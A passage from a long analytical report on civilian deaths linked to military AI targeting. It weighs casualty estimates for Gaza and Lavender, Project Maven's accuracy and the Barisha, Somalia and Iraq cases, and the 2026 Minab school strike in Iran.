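Epicentre/MSF's survey of staff households found a lower death rate, 0.41 per 10,000 people per day from all causes. That implies that about 2% of household members had died by early 2025, whereas Spagat and colleagues estimate that violence alone had killed 3–4% of Gaza's population by then. The survey covered only 2,523 people, and aid workers' families may have been safer than others. Although an undercount is well established, the gap is still another reason to treat its size, and the estimate of 75,200,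 as uncertain.

### Israel's reported acceptance in January 2026

At the end of January 2026, when the Gaza health ministry's toll was 71,667, Israeli media quoted senior military officials as accepting that about 70,000 Palestinians had been killed. The military's spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, denied that it had accepted the ministry's figures, according to The New Arab's *Israel denies accepting Gaza health ministry death toll* (2026). Israel's official position did not change, but the officials' remarks fit earlier reports that the military privately considered the ministry's figures reliable.

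The officials said the proportion of militants among the dead was still under review, according to Arab News' *Israeli military accepts Gaza Health Ministry’s toll of conflict deaths* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Israel accepts Gaza Health Ministry’s estimate of 70,000 Palestinians killed during war* (2026) cites an estimate of dead militants that would mean more than three civilians were killed for every militant.

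### What Israel said about fighters, and what its database held

Israel's earlier public claims were much lower. In December 2023 a military spokesman said that the army had killed two civilians for every militant. The following May, Netanyahu put the ratio at about one to one. In August 2025, +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian published figures from a classified database kept by Israel's Military Intelligence Directorate. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* sets them beside the public claims:

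| Date | Source | Militants killed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Senior security official | more than 10,000 |
| December 2023 | Military assessment for the government | 7,860 |
| February 2024 | The military | 13,000, then 12,000 a week later |
| August 2024 | The military | 17,000 |
| October 2024 | The military | 14,000 "with high probability" |
| January 2025 | Herzi Halevi, chief of staff | 20,000 |
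| May 2025 | Intelligence database | about 8,900 |
| June 2025 | Military sources quoted by an Israeli research centre | 23,000 |

Several of these totals are lower than earlier ones, which can happen only if the earlier totals were wrong or used a different method. A security source said the early figures came largely from commanders' reports of how many "terrorists" they had killed. Intelligence sources traced some of the later claims to a database kept by the army's Southern Command, which estimated about 17,000 dead militants without a list of names.

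The intelligence database individually lists 47,653 people whom the directorate considers active in the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. The list is based mostly on documents that the army captured from the groups. By May 2025, the database had recorded 7,330 of these people as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead. A source said that a specific piece of intelligence supports each death recorded as certain.

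The ministry's toll at that time was about 53,000. If it included all 8,900 militants, civilians made up

1 − 8,900 / 53,000 = 83%

of the dead. Counting only the certain deaths gives 86%. Therese Pettersson of the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which tracks wars worldwide, said that such a high proportion of civilians was very rare over a whole war.

### Testing the 83% figure

"At least 83%" is too strong, because the database misses some fighters. The sources said it leaves out members whom the army killed but could not identify, and people who joined the fighting without belonging to either group. It may also miss new recruits. American intelligence estimated that Hamas had recruited 15,000 people during the war.

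The total may also be too low. If the ministry was still missing 35% of violent deaths in May 2025, as the household survey found for January, the real toll was about 81,000. The civilian share depends on both numbers:

| Militants killed by May 2025 | Civilian share if 53,000 died | Civilian share if 81,000 died |
|---|---|---|
| 8,900 (the database) | 83% | 89% |
| 17,800 (one unnamed militant for each named one) | 66% | 78% |
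| 23,000 (the military sources' figure) | 57% | 72% |

The age and sex of the dead help rule out some of these possibilities. In the household survey, 56% of those who died violently were women, children or people over 64, which roughly matches the ministry's own records. If the same was true of the 53,000, about 23,000 of them were men aged 18 to 64. For the military sources' figure to be right, nearly all of those men would have to have been fighters, unless many teenagers were too. The figure is plausible only if the ministry missed many deaths, which Israel has not argued.

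Netanyahu's ratio fails the same test. The toll was about 35,000 when he first gave it, which implied around 17,500 dead militants. In the LSHTM study, which covers almost the same period, 59% of the dead were women, children and elderly people. At that rate, about 14,400 of the 35,000 were men of other ages, so his ratio would be too high even if all of them were fighters.

The ministry's list for October 2023 allows a rough check that does not depend on Israeli intelligence. It contains 3,843 males and 2,902 females. According to Lavender's operators, the armed groups had no women in their ranks. If equal numbers of male and female civilians died, the 941 additional males would be fighters, about 14% of the dead. This is close to the database's result for the whole war. However, civilian men may take more risks than women to find food or rescue people, and the list mostly covers the weeks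 before the ground invasion, in which Israeli troops met more fighters face to face.

If the army wrongly recorded some of the dead as terrorists, the true civilian share would be higher. "People are promoted to the rank of terrorist after their death," said an intelligence source who had accompanied troops. In Rafah, in southern Gaza, a battalion killed about 100 people and recorded them as terrorists, but one of its officers testified that all but two had been unarmed, though that does not prove they were civilians. The Israeli newspaper Haaretz found stronger evidence in central Gaza, where the army could confirm only 10 of 200 supposed terrorists as Hamas members. American forces had used the "enemy killed in action" label in much the same way in Afghanistan.

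Commanders also had an incentive to report more dead militants. The head of Unit 8200 sent his staff a daily "war dashboard" showing the running total as a measure of success. The intelligence database should be less vulnerable to this, because an analyst has to link each death to a name. However, captured membership lists may be out of date. The reporters also received only the numbers, without the names or the evidence, so they could not check any of the entries.

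The military confirmed that the database exists and at first did not dispute the figures. Three weeks later, after The Guardian asked about the same data, it called the figures "incorrect" and said they did not reflect the data in its systems, but it gave no other figures. Muhammad Shehada, a Palestinian analyst, said that Hamas and Islamic Jihad officials had given him an estimate of about 6,500 dead members in December 2024, including politicians. The officials have reasons to play down their losses, so their estimate supports the database only weakly.

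Civilians probably made up between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the dead by May 2025, and their share may have been higher in the following months. The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) reports data from the conflict monitor ACLED indicating that about 15 of every 16 people killed after Israel renewed its offensive in March 2025 were civilians.

### Why the civilian share is not an error rate

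A civilian share of 83% is possible even if the army identified every target correctly. Suppose it bombs 100 houses, each containing five civilians and one man it has marked as a militant, and kills everyone. If all 100 men are militants, civilians make up 500 of the 600 dead, or 83%. If ten of the men are civilians whom software marked by mistake, the share rises only to 85%. Even if half the men are civilians, it is 92%. If each marked man had been alone, the civilian share would equal the share of men marked by mistake.

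The number of people in a targeted house affects the civilian share of deaths far more than the accuracy of the identification does. Under the limits Israeli officers described, a strike on one correctly identified junior militant could kill 20 civilians, or 95% of the dead. Airwars' *Patterns of harm analysis* recorded at least 65 incidents in October 2023 that each killed 20 or more civilians. Those incidents account for at least 1,300 of the 5,139 civilian deaths it documented that month, and most of the people killed in them were presumably bystanders.

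Many other deaths had nothing to do with marking individuals. Soldiers shot people at close range, and some strikes targeted buildings. The total toll includes all of these deaths, so a low civilian share would not prove that Lavender was accurate either.

The intelligence database cannot supply the missing error rate, because it lists known members and records which have died. A civilian whom the army targeted by mistake does not appear in it unless an analyst has also confused him with someone on the list.

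## Project Maven: object detection and civilian harm, 2017–2024

Unlike Lavender, Project Maven has some public accuracy figures, but they measure the simpler task of recognising an object, such as a truck, in an image. The Pentagon launched Maven in April 2017 to search drone video. Analysts were sometimes reviewing as little as 4% of what the drones collected, according to The Verge's *How Project Maven taught the military to love AI*.

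Officials presented Maven as an intelligence tool. But *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* (Manson, 2026) reports that its chief, the Marine colonel Drew Cukor, and his backers meant from the outset to use it for targeting. Cukor also pushed the military to use minimally tested systems in real wars, because he thought that was the only way to improve them. Much of what the public knows about Maven comes from the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson's book. A review of her book, *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), notes that the project has long been exempt from freedom-of-information requests and that its leaders may sometimes have given her a curated view.

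### From a drone image to a list of targets

Maven's detection software learns from pictures in which people have labelled the objects. Training a single algorithm can take 10,000 images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of the book. The software then looks for similar shapes in new images. It examines drone video one still frame at a time, so early versions often recognised an object in one frame and lost it in the next. The markers on detected objects flickered on and off, which distracted the analysts, Manson told Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026). The developers also had to choose between marking a person with a box and using a coloured blob, which could hide a weapon on the person's shoulder.

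The detections feed into a separate product, the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built after Google left the project in 2018. The platform puts many sources on one map, and the version that U.S. Central Command was using in 2024 had 179 data feeds, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Possible targets appear in yellow, and friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue. A user can check a detection, compare the aircraft or launchers within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack on the same screen.

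In a 2020 exercise in North Carolina, Maven's software scanned satellite images, picked out a decommissioned tank and prompted soldiers to confirm it. It then sent a message to a rocket launcher, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). The Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which ran the exercise, had previously needed people at six steps of the process. With Maven, it needed them at two, deciding to act and acting, though they could also supervise the software as it collected data.

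A detection means that the software has found something that looks like a tank, a truck or a person. Detecting a tank is usually enough to identify a lawful target, because civilians do not own tanks. Labeling a van "vehicle" does not establish who is driving, whether the driver is a lawful target or who else is inside. The strike cell in Kabul detected Zemari Ahmadi's car but wrongly judged him to be a lawful target. Combining feeds can add evidence, such as a suspect's phone signal from the same spot, but then the identification depends on who is carrying the phone.

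### How accurate was it?

The best-known comparison of Maven with human analysts comes from a February 2024 Bloomberg report. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, compared with 84% for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. Maven's training images were mostly of deserts, and its success rate dropped elsewhere. Several other figures have come out since, mainly through Manson's book. One set appears in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of an article in The Intercept.

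| Where the software was used | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Somalia, in the early deployment | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| First models, in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions | Below 30% accurate, at times below 10% | Bot Mutiny |
| Afghanistan, then the Philippines | 70% success, falling to 30% against jungle | *Point, click, destroy* |
| Ukraine, long after deployment | Ten incorrect detections per square kilometre | *Point, click, destroy* |

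These figures do not all measure the same thing. Software can miss a real object or mark one that is not there, and a single "success rate" of 60% does not separate the two errors. The Ukrainian figure counts only false detections, which add up quickly over a large area. If the software searches 100 square kilometres containing 50 military vehicles and finds 60% of them, it marks 30 real vehicles and, at the Ukrainian rate, 1,000 things that are not military vehicles, so about 3% of its detections are correct.

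A person can quickly reject most false detections. Early algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses and rocks as buildings, and anyone looking at the picture could see the mistake. Someone reviewing a Lavender score had no comparable image to show whether a man belonged to Hamas. When Maven correctly marks a van, its reviewer faces the same difficulty because the uncertainty is about the people inside.

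The percentages also describe software from 2024 and earlier, and the military has since gathered far more training data. Later figures from officials mostly measure speed. In 2025 the head of the intelligence agency that ran Maven's image analysis said it could make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that the public still needed concrete examples of where the algorithms were and were not reliable.

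### The van at Barisha, October 2019

On the night of 26 October 2019, American special forces raided a compound near Barisha, in north-west Syria, where the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi was hiding. Barakat Ahmad Barakat, a 35-year-old labourer, was going home from work at an olive press. Two friends, the cousins Khaled Mustafa Qurmo, 27, and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, 30, were driving him in their van.

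Most of the American surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack, according to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), a joint investigation by Airwars and The Intercept. The investigation takes this detail from Manson's book. Maven's part in the raid was not public until the book appeared.

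NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) reconstructs the next minute from a secret military report that NPR obtained by suing the Pentagon. At 11:26 p.m. troops saw the van approach a junction where Americans had just been fighting. It turned towards the compound, about 344 metres from the ground troops ahead, and drove another 165 metres without anyone trying to stop it. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots about 15 metres in front of the van, then hit it when it kept going. If the van was travelling at 15 miles an hour, the driver would have had two or three seconds to react on an unlit road.

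The men ran from the van, and one of them collapsed with shrapnel in his legs. Barakat was holding him when a helicopter fired again, killing both cousins and tearing off Barakat's right hand.

Early detection is valuable because it gives people time to find out more or give a warning. At the speed NPR assumed, the van took about 25 seconds to cover those 165 metres, and the Americans did not warn the driver in that time. They had fired near the village earlier to keep civilians indoors, but Barakat said he and his friends saw no such warning.

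The published accounts credit Maven with finding the van, and people then judged it hostile because of its direction and its failure to stop. It is uncertain how much the software changed the outcome. The van was less than a minute from the troops on the road, who would probably have noticed it anyway and might have been even quicker to fire if it had surprised them at close range.

Central Command investigated and ruled that the men were "enemy combatants", although they had not fired and the military found no evidence of weapons. Its spokesman, Bill Urban, said that the van had accelerated after the warning shots and that the men had then run towards the compound without raising their hands, according to NPR's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020). He also ruled out any payment. Dana Pittard, a retired general, thought the troops were justified in protecting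 themselves, but he also found the driver's reaction understandable, because a driver who sees a shot in the dark and cannot tell where it came from may well accelerate.

The evidence that the men were combatants is very weak. A pilot thought he saw secondary explosions from weapons on board, but the military's reviewers could not establish what had exploded, and they never contacted Barakat. The analyst who summarised the case recommended adding a top-secret annex on why the men counted as belligerents, if the intelligence supported it. In March 2023 Central Command found no record that anyone had written one.

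The reviewers also faulted the photographs of the burnt van for lacking metadata, the hidden record of when and where a camera took a picture. Most social media sites remove metadata automatically. Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm* notes that the military had not asked for it in any of 93 earlier requests to Airwars for more information. An advocacy group holds receipts showing that Barakat had been taking olives to a press in the days before the raid. The receipts don't prove what he was doing that night, but they fit his account, and no public evidence contradicts it. The Pentagon opened a second review in 2023 and never released the results.

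### Somalia before and after December 2017

Maven's first algorithms reached Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by American special forces, in December 2017. Manson told Hendrix that the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there "wouldn't ruffle so many feathers". Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration into existing systems, called the country "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars, according to Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), the Airwars version of the investigation.

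Airwars has tracked reported American strikes in Somalia since 2007. Namir Shabibi used its records to compare the two years before Maven arrived with the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the totals, from which the averages in the third row follow:

| | Two years before | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
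| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | about 1.5 times |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths comes from the larger number of strikes. If strikes had continued to kill an average of 0.39 civilians each, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 come from strikes becoming deadlier.

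Even the evidence that strikes became deadlier is weak. The rates of one in seven and one in five represent about nine of 64 strikes and about 31 of 153. If the underlying risk had not changed, chance alone would produce a gap of that size roughly a quarter of the time.

The timing also makes it harder to isolate Project Maven's effect on civilian harm, because the rules for strikes in Somalia were loosened the same year. In March 2017 President Donald Trump reportedly designated parts of the country "areas of active hostilities", which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Donald Bolduc, then commander of American special operations in Africa, told The Intercept (2020) that the burden of proof over who could be a target "changed dramatically". The Nation's *Death From Above* reports that commanders could now attack anyone they judged to be a member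 of the armed group al-Shabaab, whereas previously the person also had to pose a threat to the United States. Fewer agencies had to vet an attack. Shabibi acknowledges these changes in the article, and also cites the delegation of approval to lower-ranking officers and greater use of private contractors.

All of this would be expected to increase strikes and civilian deaths even without any software. The "before" period also mixes about 15 months under the strict rules with nine under the loose ones, while the "after" period falls entirely under the loose ones. Comparing only the nine months under the loose rules with the months after Maven arrived would be fairer, but would leave even fewer strikes to count.

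December 2017 is also a doubtful starting date for any effect of the software. The operators at Baledogle found the first algorithms useless and disconnected them, and Manson writes that Maven "may as well have been in a closet". The operators resumed using it only after the project sent someone to work alongside them, so Maven could not have influenced the strikes for at least part of the "after" period.

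Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts civilian deaths over the whole campaign since 2007 at 91 to 167, counting only incidents it grades "fair" or that American forces have confirmed. American forces have confirmed five deaths in all. Shabibi's minimum for just four of those years is 104, so his comparison probably includes incidents with weaker evidence, such as those with a single source.

Strikes and reported civilian deaths in Somalia rose after Maven arrived, so the country is not a clear example of AI making war safer for civilians. But the figures do not show that Maven caused any of the deaths. Nor do they rule out that it prevented some, because deaths might have risen even further under the looser rules without it. Shabibi accepts that the Pentagon's secrecy about which strikes used AI makes AI's role in civilian harm "nigh impossible" to establish from a large sample. The article's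 headline, which says that civilian deaths rose when the military implemented AI, is accurate about the timing but suggests that AI was the cause.

Repeating the comparison for recent years would be harder. According to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026), Africa Command has reported at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026 but stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

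### One death in Iraq, February 2024

Investigators can't establish whether AI contributed to a particular death without knowing whether the military used it in that strike. On the night of 2 February 2024, the United States attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, after a drone killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. Later that month, Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that Maven's algorithms had helped to find the targets. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," she said. This was the first time the American military had publicly said that it used AI to help find targets for specific strikes.

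The Pentagon later accepted that the strikes had killed one civilian. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation with The Independent, identified him as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student. His brother Anmar said a strike had hit a parked car a few metres from where he was standing. The family received a condolence letter dated January 2025 that did not describe the strike. They received no compensation.

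When Airwars asked about the software, a Central Command spokesperson first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. These statements could both be true if nobody recorded whether AI was used, but then the first is not evidence that people found the target unaided. Airwars has read hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target.

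This weakens one argument for Maven. Its supporters told Manson that the system could make armed forces more accountable because it tags every piece of data, so investigators can trace each one. If so, Central Command should be able to look up whether an algorithm marked that car. Either the system did not keep such a record in 2024, or the people who handled the complaint could not or did not consult it.

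Airwars' title reasonably includes a question mark, because even a full record might not show that the software was at fault. Al-Rawi appears to have been a bystander, and Maven could have marked the car correctly while the planners failed to notice a man beside it.

### Can better detection save civilians?

Supporters of Maven claim that the precision of algorithms will limit both civilian deaths and attacks on friendly forces. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that the technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". Software could plausibly help because strikes often kill civilians whom nobody noticed, as Azmat Khan found in Iraq and Syria, and software can monitor the whole image without the fatigue that affects human analysts.

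The best evidence that the software could help protect civilians is a test on a single video. American forces were about to launch a drone strike when an analyst noticed that a shepherd had walked into view. The analyst had taken 40 seconds to see him. *Point, click, destroy* reports that when the Maven team later ran the same video through the software, it detected the man in less than a second. The time saved can be enough to stop a strike. In Somalia, an algorithm also spotted someone hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed, but that alert served to protect the raiding force.

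These are real successes, but they are anecdotes, and people who worked on Maven had reason to remember them. The people in them were also visible on camera. Software cannot detect a family under a roof or a man beneath a shop awning any better than an analyst can, and many of the deaths Khan investigated were of people out of view in this way.

One member of the Maven team wrote on LinkedIn that the ten civilians killed in Kabul in 2021 would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. Software might well have flagged the child who was visible two minutes before the launch. But the strike cell's main mistake was about what Ahmadi was doing, and a correct label of "car" or "person" would not have corrected it. A warning about the child would also have had to reach someone willing to act on it. At Uruzgan, human screeners reported children, but the attack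 still went ahead.

Another team member, who had witnessed American forces attack their own side in 2011, told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human", but in the 2024 tests it was worse at recognising objects. People and software together could still do better than either alone if the software catches what people miss and people discard its false detections. The 60% and 84% figures do not show whether they would, because they measure people and software separately.

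Total civilian harm depends as much on the number of strikes as on the harm each one does. An official told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to 5,000. If commanders used all of the first increase, civilian deaths per strike would have to fall by 90% to keep the daily toll the same. They don't have to use all of it, and faster strikes might shorten a campaign. But Central Command, using Maven, hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of its 2026 war with Iran.

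The military could learn a good deal more from the video it already holds of many strikes in which it later accepted that civilians died. Running current software over that video, as the Maven team did with the shepherd, would show how many of the victims the software marks before the weapon is released. The test would also have to count the rocks and shadows that the software marks as people, because a crew that sees false warnings all day will learn to ignore them.

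## The school in Minab, February 2026

When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, American planners were already using the Maven Smart System to suggest targets, rank them and supply their coordinates. That morning an American missile strike destroyed a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The planners had to identify a building rather than a person, and their main database still described what the building had been about ten years earlier.

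### The morning of the strike

The Shajareh Tayyebeh ("Good Tree") school stood beside a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's paramilitary force, on land that had once belonged to the base. It was one of more than 30 schools of that name for families close to the Guard or other state institutions, according to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*. Some pupils were children of officers at the base, but were still civilians themselves. Others came from the town, where most people belong to the Baluch minority.

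It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40, and the staff phoned parents to collect their children. A satellite image from about 10:30 shows the compound undamaged, and the provincial governor put the strike at around 10:45, according to the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*. But Abdollah Karyanipak, a municipal worker, said he arrived at about 11:20 and was waiting outside the front door when the first missile hit. His sons, aged seven and eight, died. Karyanipak spoke to the newspaper in the presence of a media organisation with government ties.

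Munitions hit at least five buildings in the compound, but the Associated Press could not establish how many hit the school. Eight munitions experts who watched a video of a strike next to the school saw what appeared to be a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that neither Iran nor Israel has.

### An entry ten years out of date

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps a database of thousands of possible targets. Each has a number and an agency that is supposed to keep its entry current. For the Minab site, that was probably either the DIA itself or the intelligence staff of Central Command, the headquarters running the war, a person familiar with the process told the Washington Post. The building and the records developed as follows:

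| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | Fences and walls cut the building off from the base, and separate public entrances open |
| 2017 | A play area is visible on Google Earth |
| 2018 | A satellite image shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings |
| 2019 | An American analyst notices the changes |
| 2022 | More walls separate a clinic in the same complex |
| February 2026 | The target data still labels the school as military |

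The Washington Post and The New York Times (2026) used satellite images to date the walls and entrances, and their dates roughly agree. A newsletter article by Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, reports the 2018 image and the analyst's discovery. It summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. According to the article, the analyst logged the finding in a system not connected to the main database. An American official similarly told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before and that the information had not been shared properly between agencies. The two accounts may come from the same people.

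The DIA passed Central Command a "target coding" that labelled the school as a military target, and officers there used it to create the coordinates for the missile. When an entry is old, intelligence officers are expected to check it against satellite images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. A recent image would have shown blue and pink walls and a sports field painted on the asphalt. In March, investigators still did not know why nobody had checked the entry. The DIA had given Iran's navy low priority and concentrated on the country's missiles and on China and North Korea.

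Cohen's July CNN report, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites sources who said commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The commanders had this general warning but never received the analyst's specific information that the building had changed.

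It is still unclear what the Americans believed the building to be. One person told the Washington Post that it was on the list as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. Cohen's sources described the intended target as a naval base. A UN inquiry found that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. If that is right, the Americans acted on a tip about who was there without checking what the building was.

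A database like this one becomes less accurate even if every entry was correct on the day somebody wrote it. If a share *c* of military buildings passes to civilian use each year and nobody rechecks them, then after *t* years

share of wrong entries = 1 − (1 − *c*)ᵗ

Suppose one building in a thousand changes use each year. After ten years, about 1% of the entries are wrong, so a force that attacks 1,000 of the buildings should expect about ten to have become civilian. Looking at a recent image of each site removes most of that risk.

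Armed forces made this kind of error long before Maven. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site. The strike killed three people. George Tenet, then the agency's director, told Congress that database maintenance had "suffered in recent years as our work force has been spread thin".

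### A thousand targets in a day

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. By 11 March they had hit 5,500, or roughly 400 a day after the first day. The missiles hit the school during the busiest part of the campaign.

Staff must have done most of the checking before the war began. The United States had been drawing up targets in Iran for decades, and planners added hundreds more in the weeks beforehand. Normally, lawyers review each nominated target and a three-star commander approves it. Three people who knew the process told the Washington Post that the older targets may not have gone through these steps again. Erfan reports that an extensive assault was ordered in the last days of February, which left much less time than in past conflicts. With Maven, staff built and vetted target lists in minutes instead of hours.

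The New York Times noted that information sometimes goes unverified in a fast-moving situation such as the opening days of a war. But the United States chose the day the war began, and the walls around the school had been standing for about ten years.

Defence secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts to the 2022 civilian harm plan had reduced Central Command's civilian harm team from ten people to one, and no civilian harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike, according to Erfan. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that the cuts also stopped the centre's work on updating the no-strike lists. Those lists were already known to be out of date when he worked there, so the cuts did not create the problem.

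It is uncertain whether ten people would have found the school. They could not have looked closely at 1,000 targets in a few days, and they might have relied on the same old lists. But they could at least have checked recent images of buildings on the edges of bases in towns, which are likely places for an old boundary to have moved.

### What Maven and Claude did

The American military used AI in the campaign. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said publicly that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data, and that humans would always decide what to shoot. Five people told the Washington Post that the American and Israeli militaries were using Maven. Much less is known about what the software did with the entry for the school.

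In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had looked into whether AI models or data-processing programs were to blame. They thought the error was probably human and unlikely to have been caused by new technology. A former senior defence official similarly told the Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* calls AI's role in the strike unclear, but also reports that the school had been added to "an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision", which it attributes to Central Command's preliminary assessment. In The New York Times' account of the preliminary findings, officers created the coordinates from DIA data. The claim that Maven nominated the school is therefore unproven.

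A different allegation emerged in September. Erfan's article lists overreliance on AI as one factor contributing to the strike, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts, although its headline says the Pentagon blamed AI. Some Central Command personnel had reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence in the Minab file, but it did not.

This can be true even if the officials were right in March. The software may not have helped create the error, but people may have skipped a check because they thought the software was doing it. If so, they may have taken the lack of a warning as evidence that the entry was correct, although nothing had checked it.

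Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. After the strike, however, it added functions to re-review the intelligence behind a target, look for anything that would disqualify it and flag errors that human reviewers had missed. Adding these functions was not an admission of fault, and a supplier can reasonably say that it never promised such a check. But the staff who expected one apparently did not know that, which is partly a failure of training and partly of design.

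Central Command has also tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes how Palantir had made civilian protection part of its sales pitch in Washington by November. Software is well suited to comparing an entry's date with the latest picture of the site, but it could not have found the analyst's 2019 note unless somebody had connected the system that held it. If commanders bypassed the existing warnings because they were in a hurry, they could bypass Maven's too. The new checks would be more useful if a flagged target stayed off the list until a named officer had resolved the warning.

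The American version of Maven also used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to process classified information. Two people told the Washington Post that the combination had sped up the campaign. The New York Times reported that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. Neither newspaper reported that Claude had processed the school's entry. Anthropic declined to comment to the Washington Post. The company was then suing the administration, after insisting that the military must not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

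### How many people died

| Source | Deaths | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors at the local hospital, on the day | at least 108 | not given |
| Iranian state media, as reported by the Associated Press | 168 | most |
| Iranian state media, as reported by Cohen | 182 | 168 |
| Iranian officials, as reported by The New York Times | at least 175 | most |
| Airwars | 157–168 | at least 123 |
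| UN fact-finding mission | at least 156 | not given |

The doctors warned that their figure was probably too low because many of the bodies were in pieces. The number 168 appears as the total in one version of the Iranian count and as the number of children in another. It is more likely the total, because otherwise Airwars would have missed 45 children after months of searching.

Airwars identified 157 of the dead by name from open sources. The 123 children were all 13 or younger. The 34 adults included 26 school staff, one of them pregnant, and five parents who each had at least one child among the dead. Airwars put the number of injured at 95 to 111. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) gives the UN mission's figure of at least 156.

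The names that Airwars verified come to about 90% of the 175 victims that Iranian officials reported, though there were good reasons to be wary of the Iranian figures. Iran kept most foreign journalists out, shut down the internet on the first day of the war and published no list of names for months. Its football team wore pins with the number 168 at the World Cup. Amnesty International accused the authorities of exploiting the victims' families and the surviving children for propaganda. Because most of the victims were young children, there was little room for dispute over who counted as a fighter, a question that complicates the figures from Pakistan and Gaza.

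### The president's denials

President Donald Trump blamed Iran at about the time that his own military was reaching the opposite conclusion.

| Date | The military's findings | Trump's statements |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Officers know they have hit targets nearby, and some reportedly know within hours that the United States was responsible | |
| First week of March | The first stages of the damage assessment point to the United States | 7 March: "It was done by Iran" |
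| 9–11 March | The inquiry's preliminary finding is that an American targeting mistake caused the strike | He suggests that Iran may have Tomahawks, then says he does not know about the finding |
| June and July | Central Command holds the inquiry's report, submitted in April | "I don't think it was us"; later, an American mistake "is possible" |

What Trump had been told by 7 March is not public, so he may not have known of the assessment when he first blamed Iran. Not knowing cannot explain his later statements, because newspapers had reported the preliminary finding by 11 March and he said he would accept the inquiry's results. In late June he said he had not read the Pentagon's report. According to Cohen, in July he suggested that images of American missile fragments at the site could be "AI generated", but offered no evidence.

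Hegseth mostly declined to discuss the strike while the inquiry continued, but on 10 March he alleged that Iran was firing missiles from schools and hospitals. When the Washington Post asked about the claim, his office only referred the newspaper to his remarks. The UN mission found no evidence that anyone had used the Minab school for military purposes.

### An indiscriminate attack or a mistake?

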